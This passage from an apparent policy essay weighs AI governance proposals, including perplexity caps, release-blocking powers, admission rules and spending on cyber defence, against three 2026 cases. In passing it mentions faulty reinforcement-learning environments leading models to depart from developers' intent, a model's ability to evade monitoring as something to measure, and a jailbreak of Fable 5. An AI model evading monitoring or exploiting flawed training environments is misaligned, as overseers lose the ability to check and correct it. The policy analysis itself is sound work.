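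Companies could also make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter "Z" but could still be extremely capable. Suppose one token in 200 contains that letter, and the model gives each of them a probability of one in a billion. Those tokens would add about 0.1 to the average loss, since ln(1,000,000,000) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.1. This would raise the model's perplexity by about 10%, though users would hardly notice the missing letter.

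Third, Kaplan worries that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, or practice settings, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These objections are strong against a limit that uses only perplexity, but Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements and had already acknowledged the difficulty that perplexity leaves out later training. Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think even a simple perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing down. They also consider it harder to cheat than a promise to write a convincing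 safety case, because it at least involves a definite number. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers a perplexity limit to one on computing power, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

The lack of institutions to enforce the rules is a more serious problem than the choice of scale. Constantin points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An outside body could test models on text that developers had not seen, but it would need access to unreleased models. Without such tests, each company would have to trust its competitors' figures.

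### Spending on defences, and keeping open models

The Stimson Center wants much less emphasis on who can use a model. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview, but expects open-weight models to catch up. It argues that the time and money spent on restrictions should go into faster patching and better infrastructure. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

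Cybersecurity needs more money, but some of its public funding may be cut. The Stimson Center reports that the Trump administration proposed cutting CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. Anthropic's $35 million fund for patching open-source software is a twentieth of the proposed cut.

Restrictions can also be combined with better defences, which take up half of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic asks governments to fund the national cybersecurity agency to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws, each within seven days, and to send engineers to water companies, school districts and regional hospitals. It also wants a reserve of spare control equipment for power grids, because some parts take a long time to replace after an attack.

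The strongest objection is that these improvements take years, while attackers may get comparable models in months. Upgrading every hospital's computers in time is unrealistic, and people can't be protected from a new virus the way software can be patched. But waiting lengthens the delay, and better defences help no matter which company or country the dangerous model comes from. OpenAI similarly describes a limited "defenders window" and expects open models around the world to approach today's frontier.

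#### Open-weight models as a counterweight

The Stimson Center also opposes restricting open-weight models on security grounds. It argues that these models let many people look for problems, help scientists reproduce each other's work, and can run on a user's own computers without sending data to anyone. Less wealthy countries can adapt them cheaply to local needs. If American companies offer only closed models that the US government can switch off, those countries may well choose open Chinese ones.

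This makes open models a check on both developers and governments, because users denied access by either can use an open model without approval.

Critics of publishing model weights object that a mistake would be permanent, because nobody can recall downloaded weights. Supporters can reply that the best open models trail the frontier by months, which gives everyone some warning of what open models will be able to do. That supports publishing them after similar closed models have been tested and people who protect against misuse have had time to respond, but it is a poor argument for publishing a model that is the first of its kind.

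### Testing the proposals on three cases

The table shows how each proposal would work in general. The entries for admission rules follow the sketch above.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Appeal | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to block releases | An agency, through a court | Developer's reports and an independent evaluation | Weeks or more, or at once in an emergency | Fast court review | Reports, the evaluator's opinion and probably court records |
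| Admission rules | The developer, then a reviewer | The applicant's identity, work and security | Days to weeks | To the reviewer | The criteria |
| Oversight inside companies | A company board | Tests before staff use the model | Before internal use | None outside the company | Very little |
| Shared limit | Developers together | Perplexity and other measures | Before a model passes the limit | Not specified | The limit, and perhaps companies' scores |
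| Spending on defences | Governments and infrastructure operators | Known weaknesses | Months to years | Not needed | Where the money goes |
| Open weights | Each developer | Its own tests | At once, and permanently | None | The model itself |

The next table applies them to Mythos Preview, the Fable 5 suspension and the cryptography findings.

| Proposal | April: Mythos Preview | June: Fable 5 | December: cryptography |
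|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Anthropic chose about 50 partners itself | The government barred foreign users without notice | Two companies told the US government, then published a short statement |
| Power to block releases | Anthropic's choice probably stands | Fable probably stays on sale | No decision to review |
| Admission rules | Excluded defenders can apply and appeal | No protection from a government order | Academics can appeal if a developer refuses them |
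| Oversight inside companies | Officials hear about the model earlier | No effect | Officials hear early, the public doesn't |
| Shared limit | Depends where the limit is | No effect unless it stops the model being built | Might delay the findings |
| Spending on defences | Maintainers fix more flaws | A jailbreak does less harm | Organisations replace encryption sooner |
| Open weights | No comparable model yet | Foreign users have a fallback | Academics and attackers both have one |

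#### Mythos Preview

Just Security pointed out at the time that no authority could have required Anthropic to hold the model back. The law Anthropic proposed would have changed little about the company's own decision, because a restricted launch to 50 organisations was unlikely to count as a significant risk. The law would have mattered if another company had wanted to sell a similar model to everyone.

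The public might have learned less about Mythos Preview if Anthropic had done only the minimum that law requires. Anthropic's framework calls for a system card when a developer releases a model for general access, and Mythos Preview was never released that way. The model would still have had to appear in the next risk report, but that could have been up to six months later. Anthropic published a system card on the first day anyway, but a more secretive company could have waited. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring a system card whenever anyone outside the company gets access to a more dangerous model.

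An admissions rule would have helped the defenders who spent two months lobbying to get in. It might also have slowed the launch, because Anthropic would have needed to write criteria and read applications first. A sensible version would let a developer invite the most urgent partners immediately but require it to open applications within a set period, such as 30 days.

Under the plan from Stix and colleagues, officials would have received test results before Anthropic's staff began using the model, about a month before the announcement. The effect of a perplexity limit is harder to guess. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that the model gained its hacking skills without specialised training and also surpassed earlier models in many other areas. That suggests a general measure would have registered the improvement, but it would not have shown that browsers needed patching.

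#### The Fable 5 suspension

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the June letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no formal hearing beforehand and called for a process based on technical facts.

Its own proposal would not have let an agency act on the agency's own view of the risk. An evaluator would have had to examine Amazon's report first. The agency would also have had to treat equally capable models alike, and other models could do what the report showed, according to Anthropic's tests. A judge would probably have left Fable on sale, and customers could have read the reasons.

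The same restraints would be dangerous if the jailbreak had been severe, because an evaluator might need days to reproduce it while attackers could use it the same night. The emergency order is meant for such cases, but much would depend on its terms. If it lapsed after 72 hours without a court's approval, customers would lose access for three days under a mistaken ban instead of 19. If it lasted a month, Fable's users would have been no better off under the law.

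Most of the other proposals don't apply to this case. A reviewer who hears complaints about developers can't overturn an export order, and a company board has no authority over one. Foreign customers could have used open models in the meantime, although a hospital would still have needed time to test and install one.

#### The cryptography findings

The question in this case was what to do with a discovery, which rules about releasing models hardly cover. The companies had not put the models on sale. Anthropic's framework would require prompt reports of stolen weights, deaths, loss of control and similar incidents, but not of a weakness found in a cipher. The models might have appeared in the next risk report if they were much riskier than the public ones, with the important details redacted. An evaluator would at least have seen the full text and could have told readers whether the redactions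 were justified.

Oversight inside companies fits better. A board could have decided in advance how staff should handle a dangerous discovery, and an emergency plan agreed with the government could have set out whom to tell and when. But the companies did tell the government promptly, while everyone else remained uninformed. Under this plan, too, the NSA could know months before a foreign bank did. To help the bank, the plan would need a deadline for a public warning and an outside group of cryptographers to check the warning's wording.

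A shared limit might have delayed the models that discovered the weaknesses, but this is only a guess, since nobody has said where the limit would be. If it had delayed them, a developer with weaker safeguards might have found the weaknesses first.

Spending on defences is the best of the proposals in this case. Organisations need to replace old encryption whatever the companies found, and they can do it without knowing the secret details. A government that had paid for this work years earlier would have had much less to fear in December. The spending would not have settled whether the companies should name the affected systems.
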